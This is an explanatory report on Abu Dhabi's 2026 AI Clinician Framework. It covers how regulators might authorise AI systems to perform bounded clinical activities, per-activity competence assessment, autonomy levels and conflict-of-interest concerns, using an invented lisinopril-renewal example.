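# Abu Dhabi's AI Clinician Framework: Authorising AI Systems to Perform Clinical Work

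## What Abu Dhabi published and the terms needed to understand it

On 20 October 2026 the Department of Health – Abu Dhabi (DoH), which regulates health care in one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), published the AI Clinician Framework. An AI clinician system is an AI system that performs clinical activities that would otherwise require a licensed clinician. A clinical activity is a bounded piece of clinical work, such as renewing a prescription or deciding whether a patient with a cough needs an appointment that day. Hospitals in many countries already use AI to advise doctors and write up their notes. The framework addresses the further step of having software do a piece of the doctor's work itself, and the conditions under which a regulator might permit that.

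### The announcement

The state news agency WAM and the Gulf press reported the framework's publication. Al-Ittihad's *«صحة أبوظبي» تنشر إطاراً لنظم الذكاء الاصطناعي للممارسة السريرية* (2026), an Arabic newspaper report of 159 words, is dated 20 October. Emirates 24|7's *DoH publishes AI Clinician Framework to guide responsible research* (2026), which credits WAM, followed early on 21 October. Both present the framework as the first of its kind in the world, which can only be tested by comparing it with other countries' rules. The account of the framework's contents below relies on press reports like these rather than on its own text, so a good deal remains uncertain.

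According to the Emirates 24|7 headline, the framework exists "to guide responsible research into AI clinician systems". The accompanying summary adds that it regulates how AI systems that do clinical work are to be authorised and overseen, and that patient safety and physician accountability are central to it. Neither the headline nor the summary quotes an official.

The difference matters in practice. A research framework would set out how a hospital should run a study of an AI clinician system, including which patients may take part, who watches over them and when to stop, but it would change nothing outside the study. Authorisation is a regulator's permission for a system to perform stated activities under stated conditions, and it could extend to ordinary patients in ordinary clinics. The framework probably covers both, with research first and authorisation open to systems whose studies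 go well. This is an inference, mostly from the wording of the summary, but Al-Ittihad's description of the document as a regulatory framework gives it some support. *Abu Dhabi Regulates Autonomous Clinical AI Deployment* (Yesil, 2026) also supports it, describing "formal authorization pathways" for AI that performs direct clinical tasks. Yusuf Yesil is a physician who runs a health-AI firm, and his piece takes a minute to read, so it is a lead rather than proof of what the framework contains.

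The word "clinician" in the title probably describes the kind of work the software does and not a legal status, although it suggests a machine with the standing of a doctor. The Arabic name that Al-Ittihad gives translates roughly as "the artificial intelligence framework for clinical practice", which doesn't mention a clinician. The English summary stresses the accountability of physicians, and Yesil understands the framework to rule out AI tools that make decisions unmonitored. DoH therefore does not appear to be entering software on its register of doctors.

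### What DoH controls

TradeArabia's *DoH publishes AI Clinician Framework* (2026) introduces the Department of Health – Abu Dhabi (DoH) as the emirate's healthcare regulator. In a 2018 policy, DoH states that it defines the strategy for the emirate's health system, monitors the population's health, shapes the rules, inspects for compliance and enforces them. It also licenses healthcare professionals and facilities, which gives it much of its control over patient care. Its 2026 Medication Safety Policy, for instance, applies to all healthcare professionals and facilities that hold a DoH licence.

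DoH's authority ends at the emirate's border. Dubai has its own health regulator, the Dubai Health Authority, and the International Bar Association's *How is AI in healthcare being regulated in the UAE?* describes separate AI rules for the two emirates. Federal law also applies in Abu Dhabi. One of DoH's standards lists the federal laws on medical liability and the practice of human medicine alongside DoH's manuals for professionals and providers. A DoH authorisation would therefore presumably be valid in Abu Dhabi but nowhere else in the UAE, and it could not override a federal statute.

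The framework's legal force is harder to determine, and its title is a poor guide. The International Bar Association observes that the AI policies of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, though called policies, effectively function as binding regulations for the sector. DoH has since added a Responsible AI Standard, which sets minimum requirements for AI across the emirate's licensed health entities. The new framework might be binding in the same way, or it might describe how DoH intends to use its existing powers. Neither the headline nor the summary of the announcement makes clear which is the case.

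### Licensing a person and approving a device

Regulators usually control medicine by two routes, and an AI clinician system sits awkwardly between them.

Under the older route, a regulator licenses a person. A doctor finishes medical school, passes examinations, works for some years under supervision and then applies to the regulator, which checks the record and grants a licence. The licence comes with a scope of practice, the set of activities the holder may perform. Within that scope the regulator trusts the doctor's judgement, and nobody tries to list every kind of patient the doctor might see. In return, the doctor answers personally for mistakes, and the regulator can suspend or withdraw the licence.

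The second route approves a product. A manufacturer states what a medical device is for, which patients it is for and who will use it, and submits evidence that the device is safe and works for that use. The approval covers only the stated use, so a manufacturer with approval for an adult blood-pressure monitor needs further approval to market it for newborns. In the UAE, federal authorities handle this route. According to The Law Reporters' *Regulating AI in UAE Healthcare Sector*, medical devices need a market authorisation, and standalone software can count as a device. The article names the Ministry of Health and Prevention as the authority, though the ministry may since have passed that role to another federal body.

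Suppose a 58-year-old woman takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, and her supply runs out next week. Before renewing the prescription, her doctor looks at her recent blood-pressure readings, checks her kidney function and her potassium level, which the drug can disturb, and asks about side effects and new medicines. If all is well, the doctor renews it for a few more months. If her blood pressure has risen, the dose may need to change. If she mentions that her lip swelled last week, a renewal could be dangerous, because the drug occasionally causes swelling that closes the airway. Now suppose an AI system does all of this through an app and sends the prescription to the pharmacy before any doctor has read it.

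Device approval deals with part of this. The manufacturer could limit the stated use to renewing one class of drug for adults with stable blood pressure, and could measure how often the system renews a prescription when it should not. But approving a product does not give it the power to prescribe, and the pharmacist still needs a prescription from someone legally allowed to write one. Approval also does not decide who had the duty to ask about the lip.

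A personal licence fits no better. The system has no degree and has not spent years on a ward supervised by a senior colleague. It could sit a medical examination, but examiners test a sample of what a doctor knows and assume that a person who passes can do much that they did not test. That assumption may not hold for software. A licence also attaches to one person, who sees perhaps thirty patients in a day and is the same person next month, while a program can repeat one error across thousands of patients in an afternoon, and its developer can replace it overnight with an update. The renewal system is also neither a licensed professional nor a licensed facility, the two groups DoH addresses in the Medication Safety Policy.

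The misfit is only partial. Some insulin pumps adjust a patient's dose every few minutes with no doctor involved, and regulators approve them as devices. A physician has still chosen the pump for that patient and agreed its settings, so a licensed person made the decision that the pump carries out. A hospital might likewise run the renewal system under its facility licence and take responsibility for it, much as it does for its laboratory machines. Both are workable stopgaps that a regulator could have tried instead of creating a new framework, but neither requires anyone to check whether the system renews prescriptions as safely as the clinician it replaces. Regulators have traditionally assessed this kind of competence to practise in people.

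The division of powers in the UAE may help explain why DoH took up that question. DoH licenses clinicians, while the federal government authorises devices for the market. DoH seems to have started from licensing, which it controls, when deciding how to regulate software that does clinicians' work. If so, a developer could need two permissions, a federal one for the product and one from DoH for the activity. This is an inference from the division of powers, and the framework may arrange things differently.

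### Decision support and AI clinician systems

Decision support is software that informs or advises a clinician, who makes the decision. Abu Dhabi already uses it widely. *Abu Dhabi uses AI to predict diabetes and cancer risk* (Khaleej Times, 2025) describes an AI patient risk profile that DoH introduced across all the emirate's hospitals and clinics. The software uses a patient's lifelong medical data to flag the risk of diseases such as diabetes and cancer before symptoms appear, and doctors decide whether to step in early. After the framework came out, the public message was still that doctors make the decisions. Bayoumi's (2026) article in the newspaper Emarat Al Youm is headlined *الذكاء الاصطناعي يغيّر قواعد الممارسة الطبية.. خوارزميات تتنبأ وأطباء يقررون*, the second half of which translates as "algorithms predict and doctors decide". It reports that officials and experts expect AI,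 data analysis and wearable devices to move care towards prediction and early treatment.

Some assistants come closer to being AI clinician systems. Digital Watch's *UAE launches first AI clinical platform* describes Amal, a system that the company Boston Health AI introduced with Emirates Health Services, a public provider. Amal interviews patients in Arabic, English or Urdu before they see the doctor, and writes a summary for the physician. Taking a patient's history is clinical work by ordinary standards, and a doctor who relies on the summary may never learn what the system failed to ask. But Amal is still an assistant rather than an AI clinician system, because the physician sees the patient and decides what to do.

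The distinction depends on whether the output takes effect for the patient before a clinician has made a decision about it. It has little to do with how capable the software is. The system that renewed the lisinopril would be decision support if it collected the readings, drafted the renewal and then waited for a doctor's decision. Without that wait, the same program with the same error rate is an AI clinician system.

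The distinction between software that acts and software that advises can be hard to apply in practice. A doctor who signs two hundred drafts in an hour is not really deciding, so "decision support" is a misleading label for that arrangement. A system might also renew the easy prescriptions alone and pass the doubtful ones to a doctor, which makes it an AI clinician system for some patients and an assistant for others. Passing a case to a human clinician in this way is called referral. Physician oversight means that a physician supervises the system, whether before each action, during operation or by later review. Yesil lists both among the framework's requirements. Software can therefore still count as acting if a physician checks its work every day, as long as the physician does not check each prescription before it goes out.

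Existing UAE rules strongly favour advisory AI. The Law Reporters describe a requirement that human users be able to override or reverse AI decisions that could significantly affect patient care, and infer the principle that AI should support clinical judgement, not replace it. That principle is harder to uphold with an AI clinician system. If the system renews a prescription, a doctor can reverse the renewal the next morning, but the patient may already have collected the tablets.

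### What publication did not do

A framework like this describes how an AI system could obtain permission to perform clinical work. After publication, a developer or hospital would still have to seek that permission, and DoH would still have to grant it for a particular system and particular activities. As of early December 2026, no known report describes a system that holds such an authorisation. One may still exist, because seven weeks is a short time for press coverage to catch up and DoH could conceivably approve a study without announcing it.

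The launches that did make the news in those weeks were of a different kind. On 22 October, Al Nowais (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's M42 launches AI platform to give doctors more time*, reported on Ossi, a platform from the Abu Dhabi health company M42 that is meant to cut doctors' administrative work. Its four main agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, work alongside the emirate's electronic medical records at seven of the company's centres. Iqbal (2026), in *Abu Dhabi hospitals to use AI to take paperwork out of consultation*, described the same aim for the emirate's hospitals. Yesil (2026), in *Abu Dhabi Deploys AI Assistant Across National Records*, reported the November launch of an assistant for physicians inside the emirate's health information exchange, the network through which hospitals and clinics share records.

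These products help a doctor with records and paperwork. Under the definitions above, software that does only this would not need authorisation as an AI clinician system. Despite the timing, the descriptions give no reason to treat the products as the framework's first results.

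## What the framework covers and how a system would be authorised

The summary in Emirates 24|7 divides the framework's subject into research, authorisation and oversight, which is the closest the public summaries come to a set of stages. A developer planning an application would also need to know how each activity is defined, who can apply, what standard of evidence is required and what rules apply after approval. Press reports cover a little of this, and DoH's older rules suggest some more, but the rest would have to come from the framework's text.

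### Systems and activities in scope

The framework probably covers systems based on the work they do, not the technology they use. A language model that interviews patients and a program that reads X-rays could both qualify. Yesil understands the framework to cover semi-autonomous tools as well as autonomous ones. Semi-autonomous tools presumably act alone at some steps and wait for a person at others. For instance, the system that renewed the lisinopril might extend a prescription on its own but wait for a doctor before changing the dose. If Yesil is right, a developer could not avoid the framework just by adding a human signature at one late step.

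The public summaries do not list the activities. DoH is to assess competence one activity at a time, so how broadly it defines each one matters a good deal. "Renewing prescriptions" would include insulin, blood thinners and opioids, which carry different risks. "Renewing lisinopril for adults with a year of stable readings" is narrow enough to test properly, but a developer who wanted to cover forty common drugs would need forty applications. DoH will probably have to group activities, and how it does so would largely determine the cost of applying.

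The summaries also don't list exclusions. Software for scheduling, billing or transcription should fall outside the framework, since none of that work requires a licensed clinician. Decision support should too, at least where the doctor actually makes the decision.

Other products are harder to classify. Gulf News describes Limb, an Abu Dhabi start-up whose software lets a physiotherapist build an exercise programme from their own demonstration videos and send it to the patient's phone. As long as the physiotherapist chooses the exercises, the app only delivers them. If a later version made the exercises harder whenever the patient's knee seemed to be improving, it would be doing what a physiotherapist does at a follow-up visit, and physiotherapists need licences too. The framework's title refers to clinicians in general, but the summary emphasises the accountability of physicians, so it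 is unclear how the framework applies to the work of physiotherapists, nurses or pharmacists.

General chatbots may be the largest group of systems the framework does not cover. A patient in Abu Dhabi can ask one whether to stop a tablet that is causing a cough, and act on the answer. No clinic is involved, and the company may have no office in the emirate. DoH's 2018 AI policy covers licensed providers, drug manufacturers, insurers, researchers and, as quoted by the International Bar Association, "every national and locally based international end-user" of Abu Dhabi health data. If the new framework has a similar scope, it would probably not cover a foreign company that deals directly with patients and has no local presence.

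### Applicants, evidence and the decision

Yesil's summary describes duties for both developers and healthcare providers, which suggests that each has some role in an application, but he does not say who submits it. A hospital, or a hospital and a developer together, is the likelier applicant, because DoH can inspect a hospital that misuses a system and threaten its licence, but has no such power over a software company that runs no clinic.

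If the hospital holds the authorisation, it may cover the system only as installed in that hospital. This restriction would make sense because the same program can be much more dangerous in one hospital than in another. The renewal system, for example, needs the patient's latest potassium result. One hospital's laboratory might send it results within the hour, while another's might send scanned letters that it cannot read. Developers would prefer an authorisation that covers the product wherever it is used, as device approval does. Small clinics might too, because they have too few patients to run a convincing study of their own.

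DoH undertakes to make its regulatory controls evidence-based "as far as possible". This general principle concerns how DoH writes rules and sets no numerical target for applicants. The summaries of the framework contain no maximum error rate, minimum number of patients or required type of study.

Those numbers would largely determine how hard an authorisation is to get. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/*n*. So if a hospital checks 300 of the system's renewals and finds no dangerous ones, it can rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 100. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 renewals with no dangerous ones. A system that failed once in 1,000 renewals and handled 10,000 a month would still issue about ten dangerous prescriptions a month. Whether that is acceptable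 depends on how often doctors make the same mistake, so DoH would also want a figure for doctors, which many hospitals may not have.

The choice of patients also matters because foreign residents make up nearly nine in ten of the UAE's population, according to *Abu Dhabi Wants Health Systems To See Disease Coming* (Hossain, 2026), an article on a health summit that DoH convened. A study that enrolled mostly Emirati citizens, or tested the system only in Arabic and English, would provide little evidence of how well the system questions a construction worker who is trying to describe dizziness in Malayalam.

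A careful applicant would probably gather evidence in steps. The developer would first run the system on old records, then run it alongside doctors without influencing their decisions. Next, the system would propose renewals for real patients, with a doctor approving each one. The developer would remove the doctor's approval only after that stage. The framework pairs research with authorisation, which fits this sequence, but the public summaries do not show that DoH requires these steps.

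DoH presumably makes the final decision, but the summaries do not name an office, an expert panel or an outside assessor. One candidate is the Data and Digital Governance Office, which owns the Responsible AI Standard, although the staff who license doctors and inspect clinics probably know more about how prescribing goes wrong. Yesil writes that regulators have yet to prove they can evaluate complex adaptive algorithms at scale without stalling deployment in hospitals. An adaptive algorithm changes as it learns from new data, so the version used on patients might differ from the one an assessor approved.

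An applicant would also want to know how long a decision takes, what it costs and where to appeal. Whether DoH will publish its reasons matters more to patients, because without those reasons a doctor at another hospital could not tell whether the evidence behind an authorisation applies to the patients there.

### Conditions, suspension and withdrawal

The conditions include physician oversight and referral, and Yesil adds that complex cases must go to a human physician immediately. An authorisation could also restrict a system to particular sites, age groups, drugs or monthly volumes. For software, the most useful restriction might be on the version. If DoH authorised only the version that the hospital tested, the developer could not quietly replace it with an untested one. But the developer would have to wait for DoH before fixing a security flaw or correcting an error that was already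 harming patients. Regulators can avoid this delay by agreeing in advance which changes need a fresh review. It is unclear from the summaries whether DoH has done so.

They also don't cover how an authorisation would be expanded. After six good months with lisinopril, a hospital might ask to add a second drug, which calls for evidence that the system handles the new medicine. Or it might ask to drop the doctor's check on each renewal, which calls for evidence of how the system behaves when nobody catches its mistakes. Six months of corrected drafts would help with the second request only if the hospital had recorded every correction and worked out what would have happened without it.

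Gulf News reports that DoH has already revoked one doctor's licence and suspended another doctor over violations involving controlled medicines. DoH can also act on breaches involving AI. *A healthy start to AI regulation*, a note by the law firm Al Tamimi, explains that DoH can sanction breaches of the 2018 policy and monitors compliance through audit inspections and reports from healthcare users. These inspections and reports could also alert DoH to a failing AI clinician system.

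Suspending an AI system would be more disruptive than suspending a doctor. If 4,000 patients rely on the system for their renewals and DoH suspends it, other clinicians must take over their prescriptions, some of which run out that week. A sensible authorisation would require the hospital to keep enough staff to take the work back. That would reduce the savings that made the system attractive, so hospitals would have some reason to resist this requirement.

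### Legal force

DoH's rules distinguish policies, which are meant to keep regulation consistent, from standards, which set minimum requirements, define the roles of providers, professionals and insurers, and create what DoH calls "reciprocal binding responsibilities". The new document is titled a "framework", which places it in neither category. DoH may issue a standard to fix the expected quality or safety of a product, process or service, which suggests that it could write one for AI clinician systems without new powers.

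DoH's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Standard* (2025) is an example of a binding DoH document. It has a reference number, a version number, a named owner and an effective date of October 2025, and it applies to DoH's own offices as well as the emirate's healthcare system. DoH's procedure for such a standard includes approval by a policy evaluation committee and an implementation plan. The public summaries of the framework give no reference number or effective date. Journalists rarely print reference numbers, so the missing number is little evidence that the framework is not binding. The missing date is slightly stronger evidence, because the announcement of a rule that hospitals had to obey from a particular day would normally include that day.

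The 2018 AI policy is a reason not to read too much into this, since DoH simply made it effective on publication.

The framework probably binds only those who want to use an AI clinician system. A hospital that wanted one would need permission from DoH, which could enforce this through the hospital's existing licence. If the framework turns out to be only guidance, a hospital that ignored it would still have to explain under ordinary medical law why unlicensed software was treating its patients.

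The framework may permit only research at first, which would be consistent with the lack of any evidence threshold in the summaries. Researchers would normally need an ethics committee's approval and the patients' consent, and they could stop the study if something went wrong.

Routine care would also require the federal device authorisation that The Law Reporters describe. If federal law demands a licensed prescriber, either the law would have to recognise the system's prescriptions or a physician would have to issue them in their own name. The second arrangement is easier to set up, but it makes the system less independent and leaves the physician answerable for decisions they may not have examined.

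DoH would probably also have to turn the framework into detailed requirements. It could include the rules for AI clinician systems in a new version of its Responsible AI Standard, which has a one-year revision period and was due for revision in October 2026, the month the framework appeared. As of early December, no revised version is publicly known.

### AI already at work in Abu Dhabi

Al Nowais reported that the agents that make up M42's Ossi are meant to relieve doctors of administrative work. Writing up a consultation for the doctor to check, or filling in an insurer's form, does not require a clinical licence, so on that description Ossi is not an AI clinician system.

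The answer could differ for a single agent, however. Choosing a blood test is a clinical decision, even though ordering one can look like administration. An agent would be doing administrative work if it ordered a test that a doctor had asked for aloud, but clinical work if it ordered one because of a pattern it found in the record and a nurse drew the blood before any doctor had looked. M42's stated purpose for Ossi does not include anything like this. But new agents can be added fairly easily to a platform built from separate agents, so DoH would do better to classify the agents than the platform.

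The assistant launched in November is part of Malaffi, the emirate's health-record exchange. Yesil calls it a "generative AI physician assistant", meaning an assistant for physicians that composes new text. The phrase can mislead because a physician assistant in the United States is a licensed professional who examines patients and prescribes medicines. The Malaffi assistant's obvious use is to help a doctor find what matters in the record of a patient who has been to three hospitals in ten years.

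That makes it decision support, but it can still cause harm. If the assistant leaves out a penicillin allergy that one hospital recorded in 2019, the doctor may prescribe penicillin, believing that the patient has no recorded allergy. The doctor still makes the decision, so the framework presumably does not apply, although the Responsible AI Standard does. The assistant would become an AI clinician system if, for example, it began stopping duplicate prescriptions across hospitals without asking anyone.

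Hospital executives are equally cautious about their own plans. At the summit Hossain was covering, Mohammad Fityan, chief medical officer of the hospital group Burjeel Holdings, told Iqbal that AI "is not replacing radiologists or physicians". Christopher Habib of NMC Healthcare, another private group, told her that AI was no substitute for good primary care. Mohammed Amin Al Saati, chief executive of M42 Bahrain, told Al-Ittihad much the same about the doctor-patient relationship. These companies employ doctors and need patients' trust, so they would have reason to say this even if they were preparing applications. Still, none of the three executives describes a product that would need the authorisation DoH has prepared for.

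DoH is also working on the use of AI assistants. Bayoumi quotes the health official Asma Al Mannai as saying that thousands of doctors have had training in AI applications and that standards now exist for using them in hospitals. Some of those doctors could later supervise AI clinician systems, but learning to use an assistant does little to prepare them to spot the errors of a system that works alone.

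### DoH's independence from local AI companies

M42 would be a natural applicant, since it treats patients and builds medical AI. It is also a partner of DoH, the regulator that would judge its application. In October 2023, DoH signed a memorandum of understanding with M42 to integrate Med42, its medical language model, across the emirate's healthcare system. According to M42's *The Department of Health – Abu Dhabi partners with M42* (2023), the model was to assist and accelerate clinical decisions.

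The ties extend to the companies behind M42. The Abu Dhabi AI group G42 and Mubadala, a state investment company, created M42 in 2023 by combining their health businesses. In May 2024, DoH signed a memorandum with Core42, a G42 company, and a local AI university to set up a training academy (DoH, *DoH partners with MBZUAI and Core42 to launch Global AI Healthcare Academy*, 2024).

Listings have also named DoH's chairman, Mansoor Ibrahim Al Mansoori, as chief executive of G42 International, part of the same group, but it is unclear whether he still held that post in October 2026. He was probably involved in presenting the framework, since Al-Ittihad's report on it includes his name among its keywords, along with that of DoH's undersecretary, Noura Al Ghaithi. If he still holds both positions, an application from M42 would go to a body whose chairman works for one of the applicant's founders.

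None of this shows that DoH has favoured M42, but there is a risk of leniency even without corruption. An assessor who finds M42's evidence weak would have to say so about a company that the department has publicly chosen as a partner, and that may be a sister company of the chairman's other employer. Some assessors would do so without hesitation, but others might ask for one more small study when they would have told an unconnected company to start again.

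Competitors could also lose out before any assessment begins. Abu Dhabi Health Data Services (ADHDS), which operates Malaffi, has been part of the M42 group. An outside developer testing a system on local records might therefore depend on a rival's sister company for the best data. DoH has also worked with foreign firms, but the AI project with the Dutch company Philips that it announced in *DoH, ADHDS and Philips are set to launch a new precedent* (2024) also went through ADHDS.

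There is a reasonable case for closeness between the regulator and the companies it oversees. A regulator that has helped to put a language model into clinics should know better than most how such models fail, and complete separation may not be possible in a small emirate with a few large health companies. Habib, whose company competes with M42 for patients, praised Abu Dhabi to Iqbal for bringing healthcare, technology and regulation "into the same conversation". That closeness makes it easier to write workable rules, but it may also make it harder for the regulator to refuse someone.

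The known safeguards against conflicts of interest are limited. DoH promises transparent regulation in its principles, and officials outside DoH would see part of the evidence in a federal device review, though they would be assessing the product and not its fitness to do a clinician's job. The public summaries of the framework mention no rule requiring officials with ties to an applicant to stand aside, and DoH is not publicly known to have replied to this concern. It could address much of the concern at fairly low cost by having assessors from outside the emirate review any application from M42 or another G42 company and publishing their findings.

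## Competence assessed one activity at a time

Under Abu Dhabi's framework, assessors judge a system's competence separately for each clinical activity. If a system passed the assessment for renewing lisinopril, its developer would need to submit new evidence before it could also decide which patients with a cough need an appointment. The summary that Emirates 24|7 published does not describe how competence is assessed. The methods discussed below come from medical training and recent proposals for clinical AI, and DoH may have chosen different ones.

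### The case against a single licence

Clinical software is unlikely to be about equally good at everything, so it is poorly suited to a single licence for the whole system, even though one licence would be simpler to run. Suppose a system performs ten activities equally often and gets 99% of cases right overall. It might be right 99% of the time in each activity, or 99.9% of the time in nine of them and only about 91% in the tenth. If the tenth is adjusting insulin doses, the overall figure understates the risk of error for patients with diabetes.

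A single licence also forces the regulator to apply one level of caution to very different kinds of work. *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics*, a proposal for training hospital robots, addresses this problem in nursing, where tasks range from fetching supplies to responding when a patient's circulation becomes unstable. Treating nursing as one domain would either limit the robot to trivial jobs or let it work independently too early on tasks where mistakes can kill. The proposal therefore divides nursing into families of tasks and permanently excludes some of them, including giving medicines.

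Enforcement also becomes easier. If the renewal system began to miss failing kidneys in patients who take metformin, a diabetes drug, DoH could suspend metformin renewals and let lisinopril renewals continue. Fewer patients would need another clinician at short notice.

Hospitals already authorise human clinicians this way. A surgeon's licence may cover surgery in general, while the hospital decides separately whether she may operate on spines. This is called clinical privileging. The Dubai Health Authority (DHA) policy on it defines privileges as permission to provide care "within defined limits" that depend on the professional's licence, competence, experience and health, among other things.

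But a clinician who is granted a privilege already holds a licence. The spine surgeon has already shown, over years of training, that she would notice if a patient was confused or bleeding. An AI clinician system has no general licence, so the assessment of each activity also has to test some of these general skills, which makes it broader than the activity's name suggests.

### Entrustable professional activities

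Medical training offers a closer precedent. Supervisors have always let trainees do more as they improve. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* describes these daily decisions as often implicit and often guided by what the service needs. On a busy ward, for example, a trainee may do a job because nobody else is free.

In 2005 the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate proposed a more deliberate approach, the entrustable professional activity (EPA). An EPA is a unit of professional work that a supervisor can observe a trainee doing and, once satisfied, hand over to them. According to *Developing a Competency-Based Learning and Assessment System for Residency Training*, the word "entrustable" was meant to stress trust and the decision that follows from it. A conventional assessment might rate a trainee's knowledge or communication,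 whereas with an EPA the supervisor decides whether the trainee can now do that work with less help.

*Proposed definition of competencies for surgical neuro-oncology training* describes a five-level scale as common. In its usual form, the levels are:

1. The trainee watches but does not perform the activity.
2. The trainee performs it with a supervisor present.
3. The trainee performs it alone, with a supervisor close enough to step in quickly.
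4. The trainee performs it without supervision.
5. The trainee supervises others who are learning it.

A trainee can need different levels of supervision for different tasks. *Barriers to achieving graduated responsibility* reports the levels that pathology residents reached on each task across training programmes. On 14 of 20 tasks in anatomic pathology, which diagnoses disease from tissue, residents in more than half of the programmes reached "oversight" supervision, where a senior doctor reviews the work afterwards. Almost all programmes reported this level for drafting a diagnosis, but none did for signing out a report, which makes the diagnosis official. Many said that trainees could not sign out reports at all. The programmes separated the two tasks because other doctors treat patients based on signed reports, even though a resident who drafts well may also be able to sign out well.

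The right level also depends on the patient. The psychology paper gives the example of a senior medical student taking a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervisor might reasonably let the student see her alone and report back. If the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain, the supervisor might want to be in the room, although the activity is the same. For DoH, this means that "taking a history" would be a poor unit of authorisation without a description of the patients.

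### Where software differs from a trainee

The analogy with trainees holds in one important respect. For both, good performance in one setting is weak evidence about performance in another. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* applies the idea of graduated trust to AI for this reason. A model may pass examination questions and still fail when it has to handle local protocols, ambiguous stories from patients or missing information. Observing the system at work in an Abu Dhabi clinic would reveal such failures where an examination could not, as it does with trainees.

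The analogy is weaker on how skills carry over from one task to the next. A trainee who renews lisinopril safely has learned why kidney function matters, and will probably consider it when treating a patient on metformin. Supervisors depend on this to run training programmes. A model's skills may carry over too, and today's best models have more knowledge of pharmacology than most trainees. But a model may not make the mistakes a trainee would. It might handle a rare drug interaction perfectly and then mistake last year's potassium result for this week's because one laboratory writes its dates differently. An assessor who has spent twenty years watching trainees has little sense of where to look for errors like that, so success on a similar task is less reliable evidence of competence for a model than for a trainee.

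A trainee who is safe one day is almost certainly safe the next, but an update may also change a model overnight, making it better on average and worse with one group of patients. Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, lists version management among the controls that generative AI needs in clinics, along with clear task boundaries and limits on autonomous action. That supports limiting each authorisation to the version the hospital tested.

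In other respects software is easier to assess than a person. An assessor can give a model 3,000 prescription renewals in a week, or give it the same patient twice with only the age changed to see whether its answer changes, neither of which is possible with a trainee. Every copy of one version is also the same model, so if the patients and records are similar, a good test result in one clinic is better evidence of how the model will perform in the next than one trainee's result is of how another trainee will perform. DoH could therefore reasonably demand much more evidence from a developer than any medical school demands from a trainee.

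### Five levels of autonomy

The EPA scale describes how closely a supervisor watches a person. A scale for software also needs to record what the system can do to a patient before anyone steps in. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should change as autonomy grows. Liu (2026) proposes a scale that defines this in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The paper came out on 24 November, five weeks after DoH's framework, and nothing suggests that DoH uses its levels. They still help to work out what an authorisation would need to specify. The right-hand column below is illustrative and applies them to the lisinopril example.

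| Level | Liu's name for it | What a renewal system might do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the doctor the latest blood-pressure and potassium results |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a renewal, and the doctor writes the prescription |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the prescription and sends it once the doctor approves it for this patient |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends the prescription itself if the patient meets fixed conditions |
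| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the patient's blood pressure for months, changing drugs and doses as readings change |

The boundary between A1 and A2 is one of the two that matter most. At A2, the software starts to prepare actions that are ready to carry out, but a person must still authorise each one. Liu requires this authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Signing two hundred drafts in an hour would not meet that standard, so a hospital that relied on such signatures could not honestly describe its system as A2.

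From A3 upwards, the software acts without a person authorising the particular case at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of clinical AI, makes the same distinction between drafting orders for a clinician to approve and placing them autonomously, and adds that human oversight matters most before an action that is serious or hard to reverse. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical one. Software whose output takes effect before a clinician has decided anything is at A3 or above, so AI clinician systems begin at A3. If Yesil is right that DoH's framework also covers semi-autonomous tools, its rules may extend to some systems at A2.

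Liu assigns a level to each task-action pair, meaning one action within one task, in the workflow where a hospital uses it, rather than to a whole product. The renewal system might be at A3 for sending an unchanged prescription, A2 for ordering a potassium test and A1 for suggesting a different drug. Separate levels avoid a single autonomy label that can hide large differences in what a system does and who remains in charge, a problem that *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, also raises. The example also shows that "renewing a prescription" may still be too broad a unit for DoH, because it contains several actions that need different amounts of supervision.

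The levels do not measure how much harm an action could do. Sending an appointment reminder and renewing warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding, could both be A3. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* rates autonomy and impact separately and sets controls according to both. DoH would need something similar to avoid requiring the same evidence for reminders as for warfarin renewals.

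Another approach is to divide the work by patient. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an algorithm should act alone on some cases and support the clinician on the rest, according to criteria set in advance. This is compatible with assessing each activity, since an authorisation can state both the activity and the patients. But a person or program must then sort the patients. If the renewal system decides who counts as "stable", that decision is a clinical activity too, and perhaps the most dangerous one, because a patient it wrongly sorts as stable is not seen by a doctor.

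### An illustrative application for prescription renewal

Liu adapts two documents for recording such permissions. An automation scope of practice lists what the system may do and under what operating conditions. An autonomy safety case links that authority to evidence from where the system is used and to the remaining risks. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. The operator must give a reasoned argument that the railway or plant is safe enough, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. The idea that authority should follow evidence also has support among doctors. A week before DoH's announcement, Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reported that a new framework from the American Medical Association would require evidence before AI is given clinical authority.

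Suppose a hospital in Abu Dhabi wants its system to renew lisinopril at A3. Everything in this example is invented, including the medical limits. The scope of practice might read as follows:

- **Permitted action:** renew lisinopril at the current dose for up to three months.
- **Patients:** adults under 75 with two recent blood-pressure readings below 140/90, and normal potassium and stable kidney function within the past year.
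- **Exclusions:** pregnancy, any history of swelling of the face or lips, and any new medicine that raises potassium.
- **Other actions:** prepare a dose change for a doctor's approval (A2), and pass any report of swelling to a physician at once.
- **Version and site:** version 4.1, at two named clinics.

The safety case then has to show that the system is good enough to act within this scope. The hospital might claim that fewer than 1 renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, meaning that two independent physicians who reviewed the record would both have refused the renewal. By the $3/n$ rule of thumb, the hospital would need about 3,000 renewals with no dangerous ones to support that claim.

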